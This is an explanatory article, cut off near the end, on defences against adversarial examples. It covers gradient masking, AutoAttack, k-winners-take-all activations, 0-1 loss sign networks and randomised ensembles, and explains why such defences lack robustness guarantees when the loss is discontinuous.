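# Gradient-free and randomised defences against adversarial examples, and why they carry no guarantee when the loss is discontinuous

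## Adversarial examples, gradients and what counts as a guarantee

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier misclassifies it. In image recognition, where most of the research has been done, the change is usually too small for a person to notice. For example, a photograph of a car still looks like a car, but the classifier labels it a dog. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace the problem to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters by editing the emails. The term dates from about 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep neural networks and showed how small the change could be.

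An adversarial example is an altered input x′ that lies close to an original input x but that the classifier doesn't assign to the true class of x. Three measures of closeness are common: the ℓ0 distance is the number of altered pixels, the ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker may alter every pixel, each by at most ε. The set of all changes within the limit is the perturbation ball, and ε is its radius. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack.

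### Threat models

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to state a threat model for every defence, which specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without one, they point out, no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness. The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The perturbation ball sets the attacker's capabilities by limiting how far the input can be changed. Carlini and colleagues concede that this kind of limit matches real threats poorly, but they think a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

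A full-access (white-box) attacker has the network, its weights and the details of the defence, while a query (black-box) attacker sees only the model's outputs. Security engineers assume that a system's design will leak, so defences are normally tested against a full-access attacker. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying, such as random numbers that the model draws afresh for each prediction. A single random vector that the model adds to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

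### From a loss to an attack

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. A loss function measures the classifier's error. The most direct is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and this is the error a user cares about. A small change to the image usually doesn't change this loss, which jumps only when the image crosses the boundary between the right class and a wrong one. The gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show an attacker how to change the image.

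Training and attacks mostly use the cross-entropy loss instead. For logits z and true class y it is

CE = −log p_y, where p_y = exp(z_y) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The quantity p_y is the probability that the model gives to the true class. Cross-entropy rises smoothly as p_y falls, so its gradient shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) turns this into a search. It starts at the original image or at a random point in the perturbation ball, computes the gradient, and moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result has left the ball, PGD projects it back to the nearest point inside, and then repeats:

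x_(t+1) = Project[ x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) ],

where θ stands for the weights of the network and L for the loss. The single-step version, which takes one step of length ε, is the fast gradient sign method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

Suppose an invented classifier has two classes and takes two pixel values, a and b. The true class's score exceeds the other's by 0.08a − 0.04b − 4.2. With both pixels at 120, this lead is 0.6, so the classifier is correct. The attacker uses PGD with a radius of 8 and a step size of 2. Darkening a and brightening b both raise the loss, so PGD does both at every step.

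| Step | Pixels (a, b) | Lead of the true class | Cross-entropy | 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120, 120 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 1 | 118, 122 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 2 | 116, 124 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 3 | 114, 126 | −0.12 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 112, 128 | −0.36 | 0.89 | 1 |

A fifth step would reach (110, 130), outside the ball, and the projection would return it to (112, 128). The cross-entropy column increases from the start, while the 0-1 column doesn't change until the attack succeeds. Because the lead in this toy example is a linear function of the pixels, one big step would have reached the same corner. In a real network, the direction of the loss gradient changes as the pixels change, so PGD recomputes the gradient after each small step.

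### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here S is the perturbation ball, δ is the change to the image, and E is the average over the data. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the worst change to each image. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights for which even that change does little harm. Adversarial training alternates between the two, attacking each batch of images and then adjusting the weights on the attacked versions.

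If the inner maximum were small at an image, no permitted change could fool the network there, and Mądry and colleagues speak of a guarantee in that sense. But nobody can generally compute this maximum for a network of realistic size. PGD finds a point with a high loss, though not necessarily the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly without outliers, which suggests that PGD comes close to the maximum. They also say that isolated, much higher peaks could still exist.

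The accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network under attack depended on how thorough the search for adversarial examples was. With the same weights, the network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 50.0% after PGD with the seven steps used in training, and 45.8% after twenty steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later ran a broader set of attacks on a CIFAR-10 model from the same work and got 44.04%. Each figure for accuracy under attack is an upper estimate of the worst-case accuracy.

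### When the gradient leads nowhere

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead to them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) gave an early description of the problem and a way around it, which is to build a substitute model, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images against the original model.

The scale of the logits alone can mask the gradient. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant changes no decision, but it pushes p_y towards 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy then shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. A gradient attack on the cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.67%, while the full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD work much better.

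Training can also cause unintended masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that adversarial training with a one-step attack has at least two very different solutions. In one, the network has no adversarial examples nearby, while in the other they remain but the one-step attack has become bad at finding them. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the second outcome to sharp curvature of the loss close to the data, which makes straight-line extrapolation from the image unreliable.

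In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design, and described three forms of it.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values before classifying the image, a small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

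Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time, for instance when the defence resizes each image by a random amount. A single gradient is then computed from one random draw and can point in almost any direction.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times and feeds each output back in as the next input. The overall slope is the product of the slopes of all the passes. Over twenty passes, it shrinks to about a millionth of its size if each pass halves it, and grows more than three thousand times larger if each pass multiplies it by 1.5.

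For randomness the standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the average behaviour of the defence. If t is a random transformation from a distribution T and f is the classifier's output, then

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σ_i ∇ₓ f(t_i(x)).

The attacker draws n transformations, computes a gradient for each and follows the mean. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues invented the method for physical objects in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), using camera angle, lighting and noise as the random transformations. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 of the photographs and "turtle" in two. The equality in the formula needs a reasonably smooth f. If f has jumps, every sampled gradient can be zero even though the average of f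 over the transformations has a clear slope.

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step ones.
- Query attacks do better than full-access ones.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation ball brings no more successes.

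Any of these is a reason for suspicion, but their absence proves little. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) constructs a defence that passes the checklist even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from obfuscation.

### AutoAttack

Because a single attack can fail in many ways, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that fail for different reasons. It has no settings to tune, and it counts a defence as broken on an image if any of the four succeeds.

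- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss is PGD with an automatic step size. It halves the step when progress stalls, which removes a common tuning error.
- Auto-PGD on the "difference of logits ratio" divides one gap between logits by another. Rescaling the logits cancels out, so it cannot flatten this loss. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, rather than the highest loss within the ball. It uses gradients of the logits.
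- Square Attack makes random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help. It sees only the model's scores, so it can work where gradients are useless.

Using different attacks helps because a model that resists one may fail against another. On one CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues, Auto-PGD left 89.48% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and none with the ratio loss. On a discontinuous network by Xiao and colleagues, FAB broke no images, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack alone cut it to 20.44% and all four attacks together cut it to 18.50%. Across 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. Croce and Hein still recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. They fixed it in advance, whereas an adaptive attack is designed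 to defeat a particular defence.

### Failed attacks and proofs

The failure of one attack is the result of one search, and the Pang model shows how little that can mean. The failure of all known attacks is much better evidence, particularly if some of them were adaptive, but someone may later invent an attack that succeeds. Only a claim that no attack can succeed is a guarantee, because it covers every point in the perturbation ball, including points that no search has visited.

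*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack achieves. This difference is never negative, so a measured worst-case loss can err only by making the model look safer than it is. Testing on more images does not correct this error if the attack is weak, although it does improve an ordinary test error, which is equally likely to come out a little high or a little low. Random noise is no substitute for a good attack either. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion.

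A certificate is a proof that no change within a given radius alters the prediction on a given input. The share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Together, the two bounds can narrow robust accuracy to a small range. For a model by Zhang and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein report a certified lower bound of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy lies between the two.

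Carlini and colleagues stress that a certificate covers only specific inputs, so it is weaker than the proofs that cryptographers give for their algorithms. It also does not cover changes outside the stated radius.

### What "gradient-free" can mean

"Gradient-free defence" can mean a model with no useful gradient for an attacker to follow, such as one that rounds its inputs, though that model may well have been trained by ordinary gradient descent. It can also mean a model trained without gradients, for example by random mutation and selection. Such a model may still be smooth, and PGD may work on it as well as on any other.

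The term "gradient-free" is sometimes also applied to training methods that replace the multi-step gradient attack with something that takes less computation. Local linearisation is gradient-free only in this loose sense, because it does use gradients. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) trains a network so that its loss stays close to a straight line throughout the perturbation ball. The gradient of the loss at the original image defines that line. The method is valid only if the loss is smooth, so its networks use the smooth softplus function instead of the more usual ReLU, which has a kink. It drops most of the multi-step attack from training, and training on ImageNet, a large image collection, ran five times faster.

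A gradient-free attack uses only the model's outputs. Uesato and colleagues used a version that estimates the slope of the loss from the difference between its values at two points on opposite sides of the current image. Carlini and colleagues recommend such attacks as a check, since an attack with full access to the model should do better. If the full-access attack does worse, gradient masking is the likely reason.

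### Jumps in the input and jumps in the weights

"Discontinuous loss" is also ambiguous, because the loss can jump as the image changes or as the weights change. In the two-pixel example, the weights are fixed and the 0-1 loss jumps as the image moves from step 2 to step 3. If the image instead stays at (120, 120) and the constant 4.2, which is one of the model's weights, is raised past 4.8, the lead turns negative and the 0-1 loss jumps again. Discontinuity in the image affects attackers and certificates, because both deal with changes to the image, and discontinuity in the weights affects training.

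A model's loss can be discontinuous in the image but not in the weights, or the other way round. If a network rounds its inputs and is smooth after that, its cross-entropy loss jumps as the image changes but varies smoothly with the weights. If it rounds each weight to +1 or −1 and is otherwise smooth, the loss jumps as the weights change but varies smoothly with the image. The cross-entropy loss of an ordinary ReLU network is continuous in both the image and the weights, but has kinks with respect to each.

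Mądry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem to justify adjusting the weights on attacked images. Under this theorem, the gradient at an inner maximum gives a direction of descent if the function is continuously differentiable. They acknowledge that the kinks in ReLU units break this assumption and that using approximate maxima also departs from the theorem, but they go ahead because the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. A loss that jumps as the weights change is even further from meeting the theorem's conditions, and where it is flat between jumps, as the 0-1 loss is, its gradient is zero and gives no direction.

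## The case for networks that are discontinuous by design

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, propose making adversarial examples hard to find, whereas most defences try to remove them. Earlier results suggest that a highly accurate classifier will always have some adversarial examples, so they want these to be "evasive rather than eliminated". The strongest attacks they knew of follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If the loss jumps at many points around every image, a gradient computed at one point describes only a tiny region, and a step along it may well fail to raise the loss.

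Athalye and colleagues had already broken several defences that used rounding or randomness to hide the gradient, because an attacker could still approximate it. Xiao and colleagues reply that their network's gradient is undefined at the jumps, so an attacker has no gradient to approximate there.

### The k-winners-take-all activation

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies an activation function to them. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) activation keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets all the others to zero:

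φ_k(y)_j = y_j if y_j is one of the k largest elements of y, and 0 otherwise.

The designer chooses a sparsity ratio r, such as 0.1, and sets k to r times the layer's width. In a convolutional network, all of a layer's outputs compete with each other, regardless of channel. The rest of the network stays the same, and computing time grows linearly with the layer's width, as it does for ReLU.

Suppose a layer has five values, k is 2, and a unit in the next layer gives the values the weights 1, 1, 2, −1 and 1. The third value then drops by 0.02.

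| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the layer | 3.00, 1.20, 2.01, 2.00, 0.50 | 3.00, 1.20, 1.99, 2.00, 0.50 |
| Values after k-WTA | 3.00, 0, 2.01, 0, 0 | 3.00, 0, 0, 2.00, 0 |
| Next unit, with k-WTA | 7.02 | 1.00 |
| Next unit, with ReLU | 6.72 | 6.68 |

The fourth value has replaced the third, and the next unit falls by 6.02, compared with 0.04 with ReLU. A smaller drop in the third value would have almost the same effect, as long as it still caused the swap. If x* is the value the two share at the moment of the swap, and W_i and W_j are the next layer's weights on the old and new winners, the jump is (W_j − W_i)x*, which here is (−1 − 2) × 2.00 = −6. Since x* is the k-th largest value in the layer, a smaller k makes both x* and the jump larger. A swap in an early layer also changes the input to every later layer and can cause more swaps there.

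A k-WTA network is a linear function of the image as long as the winners in every layer stay the same. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, but its output is continuous across the boundaries between pieces, while a k-WTA network's output generally jumps there.

### Where the jumps lie

Xiao and colleagues prove two theorems about a single layer with random Gaussian weights. Theorem 1 concerns how far an input x must move before the set of winners changes. Multiplying the whole input by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking when the biases are zero, so the theorem counts only the part of the movement at right angles to x. Call the length of that part d, and let the layer have m inputs and l outputs. If

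l ≥ C · (m / rβ) · log(m / rβ)

for a large enough constant C, then with high probability every input x′ with d²/‖x‖² ≥ β has a different set of winners from x.

The proof relies on a wide layer having many values just above or below the cut-off for winning. Moving the input lowers some winners and raises some losers, and the chance that no pair swaps shrinks exponentially as the layer widens. Because β is a squared distance, the layer must be slightly more than four times as wide to halve the distance at which a change of winners is assured.

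For realistic images, the required width is very large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each changes by 8/255 and the image is of medium brightness, β is about 0.004. With r = 0.1, the right-hand side then exceeds 100 million even if C is only 1. The first layer of ResNet-18, the network that Xiao and colleagues mainly tested, has 65,536 outputs. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a much narrower network may also jump, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does. The theorem also doesn't show how many adversarial examples the perturbation ball contains, because a new set of winners may give the right label or a wrong one.

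The loss of a k-WTA network also jumps as the weights change, which could have made gradient descent useless. Theorem 2 shows that if no two training images are multiples of each other, no unit in a wide enough layer is a winner for more than one of them. Training can then adjust the weights for one image almost independently of the others, and an adjustment rarely changes the winners. Xiao and colleagues infer from this that jumps are sparse in weight space. They add that the training loss is a sum over all the images, so a jump on a few of them hardly changes the total.

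This inference is informal. The formal version of Theorem 2 assumes that k stays fixed as the layer widens, but in Xiao and colleagues' networks k grows with the width. At a sparsity ratio of 0.1, at most ten images could have completely separate winners. They acknowledge that the sets of winners overlap in practice and describe them as weakly correlated. The training runs provide better evidence, because the loss changed mostly smoothly with the weights and ordinary gradient descent worked. Training converged slowly only at ratios of about 0.2 and below. For ordinary training at 0.1, they therefore ran 50 passes through the data at 0.2 and then lowered the ratio by 0.005 every two passes.

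### The original tests of k-WTA

Xiao and colleagues replaced ReLU with k-WTA in ResNet-18 and attacked the modified network on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255. They used 40-step PGD, three other gradient attacks and a transfer attack, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples for a different network and tries them on the target. The table gives the accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions on original and altered images.

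| Training | Activation | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, ratio 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, ratio 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | k-WTA, ratio 0.1 | 76.6% | 55.0% |

k-WTA raised accuracy under attack with every training method, at a cost of three to five points on unaltered images. The gain was not specific to one architecture: with adversarial training, DenseNet-121 rose from 46.3% to 52.4% and a wide ResNet from 43.1% to 50.4%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 rose from 42.7% to 56.9% at a radius of 0.047. Accuracy under PGD peaked at a ratio of about 0.1, and smaller ratios sharply reduced accuracy on both altered and unaltered images.

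With ordinary training, where the jumps were the only defence, gradient attacks still fooled the k-WTA network on most images. With adversarial training, k-WTA added about seven points to the 43.6% achieved with ReLU.

To see why the attacks failed more often, Xiao and colleagues plotted the loss at 2,500 points around a test image. The surface was spiky for k-WTA and much smoother for ReLU. They explain that the gradient is of little use on such a spiky surface, which also describes gradient masking. They checked for one sign of masking, that attacks without access to the model do better than gradient attacks, and did not find it. The adversarially trained k-WTA network was 67.2% accurate on adversarial examples made for an independently trained copy, compared with 50.7% under gradient attacks.

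However, Xiao and colleagues used only transfer attacks in this check and ran no query attacks, which they considered less effective than gradient attacks. Square Attack, a query attack that needs no gradient, later fooled one of their networks on most images.

### The argument against a smooth stand-in

Athalye and colleagues had a standard method for attacking defences with a non-differentiable step, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real network forwards, but computes the gradient as if that step were a smooth function with similar outputs. If a defence rounds pixel values, the attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, because a rounded value is close to the original.

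Xiao and colleagues say they know of no smooth approximation that would work for a k-WTA network. Even if one existed for a single activation, they argue, the attacker would need it in every layer, and the errors would build up quickly. In the five-number example, a continuous function that imitates the k-WTA unit has to fall from about 7 to about 1 while one value changes by 0.02, so it must be either extremely steep or inaccurate near the swap.

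This argument is plausible, but Xiao and colleagues don't prove it, and they report no experiment in which an attacker tries a stand-in and fails. An attacker may not need an accurate stand-in either, because a direction that raises the loss only slightly more often than it lowers it can be enough over many steps. The argument also applies only to attacks that estimate a gradient, which Square Attack doesn't do.

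### Networks trained on the 0-1 loss

Between its jumps, a k-WTA network still has a slope. Researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology have built networks that are completely flat between jumps. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models*, use one hidden layer with sign activations, so that each hidden unit outputs +1 or −1, and train it on the 0-1 loss itself. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the objective is

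min over W, W₀, w, w₀ of (1/2n) · Σ_i [ 1 − sign( y_i ( wᵀ sign(Wᵀx_i + W₀) + w₀ ) ) ].

Here x_i is an image, y_i is its label and n is the number of images. W and W₀ are the weights and thresholds of the hidden units, and w and w₀ are those of the output unit. Each term is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so the objective is the share of training images the network misclassifies.

The main claim Xue and colleagues make is that adversarial examples made for conventional models transfer poorly to such networks. One reason they give is that conventional losses penalise an image more the further it lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so a single outlier can tilt the boundary. The 0-1 loss penalises every error equally. The two kinds of model may therefore have different boundaries, and a change that moves an image across one need not move it across the other.

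Xue and colleagues also argue that hidden units with a sign activation can block small changes to the image. Suppose such a change lowers a hidden unit's score from 2.0 to 0.4. The output of a sigmoid unit, which is smooth, falls from 0.88 to 0.60, and several such shifts can add up to a wrong answer. A sign unit outputs +1 in both cases. They describe these reasons as intuition, not formal proofs.

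### Training by stochastic coordinate descent

The gradient of this objective is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation, the usual way of training networks, has nothing to work with. Finding even one hyperplane with the fewest errors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The group uses a trial-and-error search called stochastic coordinate descent. Starting from random weights, one pass goes as follows:

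1. Draw a random 75% of the training images from each class.
2. Take the output unit and choose some of its weights at random.
3. Change one of these weights by a fixed step, such as 0.17. Sort the images by the unit's new score, try thresholds between neighbouring scores, and note the lowest number of errors. Do the same for each of the other chosen weights, one at a time.
4. Keep the single change that reduces the errors most.
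5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for one hidden unit chosen at random.
6. Count the errors on the full training set and store the weights if they are the best so far.

Suppose a unit gives two negative images the scores −1.0 and 0.5 and two positive images the scores 0.2 and 1.4. Every threshold misclassifies at least one image. If changing a weight swaps the two middle scores, a threshold of 0.35 separates the classes, and the search keeps the change.

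Xue and colleagues ran 1,000 passes. Because the result depends on the starting weights, they trained 32 networks from different starting points and took a majority vote. For ten-class CIFAR-10, they trained a set of 32 networks for each class to separate it from the rest. Voting raised accuracy from 34.3% to 46.4%, close to the 47.4% of a matching set of sigmoid networks. Each network had only 20 hidden units, and ResNet-18 reaches over 90% on the same task. The experiments therefore don't show whether the defence would still work in a network accurate enough to be useful.

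### Attacks on images

In their main transfer test, Xue and colleagues made adversarial examples for one model and measured other models' accuracy on them. The test used two CIFAR-10 classes and a radius of 0.0625, twice the usual size.

| Model the examples were made for | Accuracy of the sigmoid network | Accuracy of the 0-1 loss network |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 88.7% | 84.2% |
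| Linear support vector machine | 0.5% | 70.1% |
| Sigmoid network | 0.4% | 63.7% |
| 0-1 loss network | 88.5% | 66.9% |

Adversarial examples did transfer poorly to the 0-1 loss network. The network was also more accurate than the sigmoid network when the attacker trained a substitute on its answers and attacked the substitute. After 20 rounds of substitute training on the same two classes, voting sets of 0-1 loss networks kept 58% accuracy, compared with 7% for sigmoid networks. But the effect depends on the data. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.3, examples made for the sigmoid network reduced the 0-1 loss network's accuracy to 42.3%. Xue and colleagues suggest that MNIST has fewer outliers, so the two models' boundaries differ less.

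The bottom right figure comes from a full-access attack. For each hidden unit in turn, the attack shifts every pixel by the full radius in the direction that pushes that unit towards flipping, and it stops if the network's answer changes. With 20 hidden units, it tries at most 20 altered versions of an image, and it never deliberately flips two units together. The attack was weak, since examples made for an entirely different network reduced accuracy further, to 63.7%. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack remains an open problem.

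A stronger attack on a network this small is fairly easy to describe. The network's output depends only on which side of each of 20 hyperplanes the image lies on. An attacker who knows the weights can list combinations of crossings that change the output, then use linear programming to check whether any point in the perturbation ball produces one of them. A vote among 32 networks involves 640 hyperplanes, which makes the search much harder.

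The group later tried PGD attacks. Xue and Roshan (2023), in *Accuracy of white box and black box adversarial attacks*, compared four kinds of ensemble on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. All four had similar mean accuracies on unaltered images, in the mid to high 80s.

| Loss | Activation | Training | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ReLU | Backpropagation | Near 0% |
| Cross-entropy | Sign | Backpropagation with an approximate gradient | Near 0% |
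| Cross-entropy | ReLU | Stochastic coordinate descent | Near 0% |
| 0-1 | Sign | Stochastic coordinate descent | 31% |

The third row shows that gradient-free training gives no protection by itself, and the second shows the same for sign activations. Xue and Roshan conclude that the 0-1 loss provides the defence. But the only ensemble with that loss also combined sign activations with gradient-free training, so the comparison can't rule out that the combination matters. An accuracy of 31% is also below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. And since the true gradient of a sign network is zero almost everywhere, PGD has to use an approximation, and a better one might lower the accuracy further.

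In *Gradient free sign activation zero one loss neural networks*, Xue (2021) extends the method to convolutional networks and tests them against query attacks that use only the predicted label. These attacks search for the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction, and Xue compares the median sizes of the changes they found. A large median can mean that the model is robust or that the search stopped before finding a smaller change. Xue and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was no indication of robustness to query attacks that don't use a substitute model.

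### Attacks on text

Xue and Roshan (2024), in *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks*, tested the approach on documents. TextFooler is a query attack that replaces important words with similar ones until the classifier's output changes. The new text should keep its meaning and grammar, a constraint that takes the place of the perturbation ball used for pixel changes. Each model was an ensemble of eight. The figures below are accuracies before and after the attack.

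| Dataset | 0-1 loss networks | Sigmoid networks | Networks with binary weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 82% → 51% | 85% → 0% | 83.8% → 21.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 85% → 54% | 87.3% → 0.2% | 85% → 32.3% |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 74% → 14% | 75% → 2.3% | 73.2% → 5.8% |
| AG news | 99% → 93% | 99% → 51.4% | 99.1% → 75.6% |

The 0-1 loss networks did best on every dataset. On IMDB, the attack made 3,279 queries against them, compared with 686 against the sigmoid networks. On single sentences, though, the attack still defeated them most of the time.

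TextFooler chooses words based on how the model's output probabilities change. A 0-1 loss network has no such probabilities, so Xue and Roshan gave it the share of the eight networks that voted for each class. That share can take only nine values, and replacing one word will often leave it unchanged. Xue and Roshan cite the poor quality of these probabilities as one reason their models are hard to deceive. It is equally a reason to think TextFooler is the wrong attack for these models, because there may be adversarial texts it cannot find.

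Their convolutional networks for text also show that the 0-1 loss and sign activations are not enough for robustness by themselves. With average pooling, which averages the +1 and −1 outputs over the document, accuracy on IMDB fell from 84.9% to 0.2% after 299 queries. With a new pooling step that counts only the +1 outputs, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 67.9%. The change in pooling therefore accounts for nearly all of that model's measured robustness.

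### Attacks by outsiders

All these results for 0-1 loss networks come from the group that designed them. Xue and Roshan also mention a public challenge to attack their CIFAR-10 models, which they described in 2024 as undefeated. The significance of that depends on how many skilled attackers tried, and the work has attracted little attention. Scopus lists six citations for *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models*. By contrast, outside attackers tested k-WTA within about a year and found it far less robust than originally reported.

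## The case for randomised classifiers

A k-WTA network or a 0-1 loss network always gives the same output for the same image, so an attacker with a copy of the network can test an altered image in private and submit it only once it works. A randomised classifier makes fresh random draws for every prediction, so the attacker has to choose the altered image before knowing how those draws will turn out. Several research groups have used game theory to work out when this uncertainty helps the defender.

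### The order of play

The simplest randomised classifier is a randomised ensemble. The defender trains several classifiers and, for each prediction, picks one at random with fixed probabilities. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) stresses that the choice must be independent of the image, because otherwise an attacker could influence it.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give the attacker everything except the draw. The attacker knows every classifier and its probability, and can query the system without limit. The defender's probabilities come first, then the attacker's choice of an altered image x′ in the perturbation ball, and the random draw comes last. The defender's expected error, or adversarial risk, is

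R(μ) = E[ max over x′ in the ball of P( h(x′) ≠ y ) ],

where μ is the probability distribution from which the defender draws the classifier h, and E is the average over images x and their classes y. The maximum stands outside the probability, so a single x′ has to work against all the possible draws. Robust accuracy is 1 − R(μ), which is now an expected value.

### Two classifiers and a coin

Suppose one pixel of an image has the value 120 and the radius is 8. Classifier f₁ is right about this image as long as the pixel is at most 124, and f₂ is right as long as it is at least 116.

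| Pixel value the attacker chooses | f₁ | f₂ | Fair coin between f₁ and f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (unaltered) | Right | Right | Always right |
| 128 | Wrong | Right | Right half the time |
| 112 | Right | Wrong | Right half the time |

Each classifier alone has a robust accuracy of 0 on this image. No value is both above 124 and below 116, so no single change fools both, and choosing between them with a fair coin gives a robust accuracy of 1/2. If the defender used f₁ with probability p, the attacker would attack whichever classifier was more likely, and robust accuracy would be the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is largest when the coin is fair.

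Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compare this to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. They define the matching penny gap of an image as the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker can fool separately, minus the largest total that one change can fool. In the example it is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. They prove that

R(μ) = (average risk of the members) − (average matching penny gap).

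A mixture is therefore never worse than its average member. It beats its best member only if the average gap exceeds the difference between the average risk and the lowest risk. If two classifiers have risks of 50% and 60%, choosing between them with equal probability beats the better one only if the average gap is more than five percentage points. Each image like the one above contributes a gap of 1/2, so more than 10% of the images must be like it.

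If the classifiers' boundaries are parallel, a change that fools one vulnerable classifier can fool them all, so the gap is zero and mixing them doesn't help. At the other extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe an infinite family of linear classifiers whose boundaries all touch the perturbation ball of a single data point, each at a different place. Each classifier alone has a risk of 1, but a random choice among all of them has a risk of 0, because any given change fools at most one of the infinitely many classifiers.

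### An attacker who pays for each change

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argue that a suitable mixture can beat any deterministic classifier. They assume two classes that overlap everywhere, so that any image could belong to either. Their attacker maximises not the risk itself but

risk − λ · cost,

where λ lies between 0 and 1, and the cost is either the share of images the attacker alters or the average distance the attacker moves them. This penalty represents limited resources or a wish to avoid detection.

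Without the penalty, the game can have a trivial equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. In an example with two bell curves on a line, the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary, and the defender's best boundary stays where it was. With the penalty, the best attack moves only correctly classified images within reach of the boundary, and moves them to the boundary or just across it.

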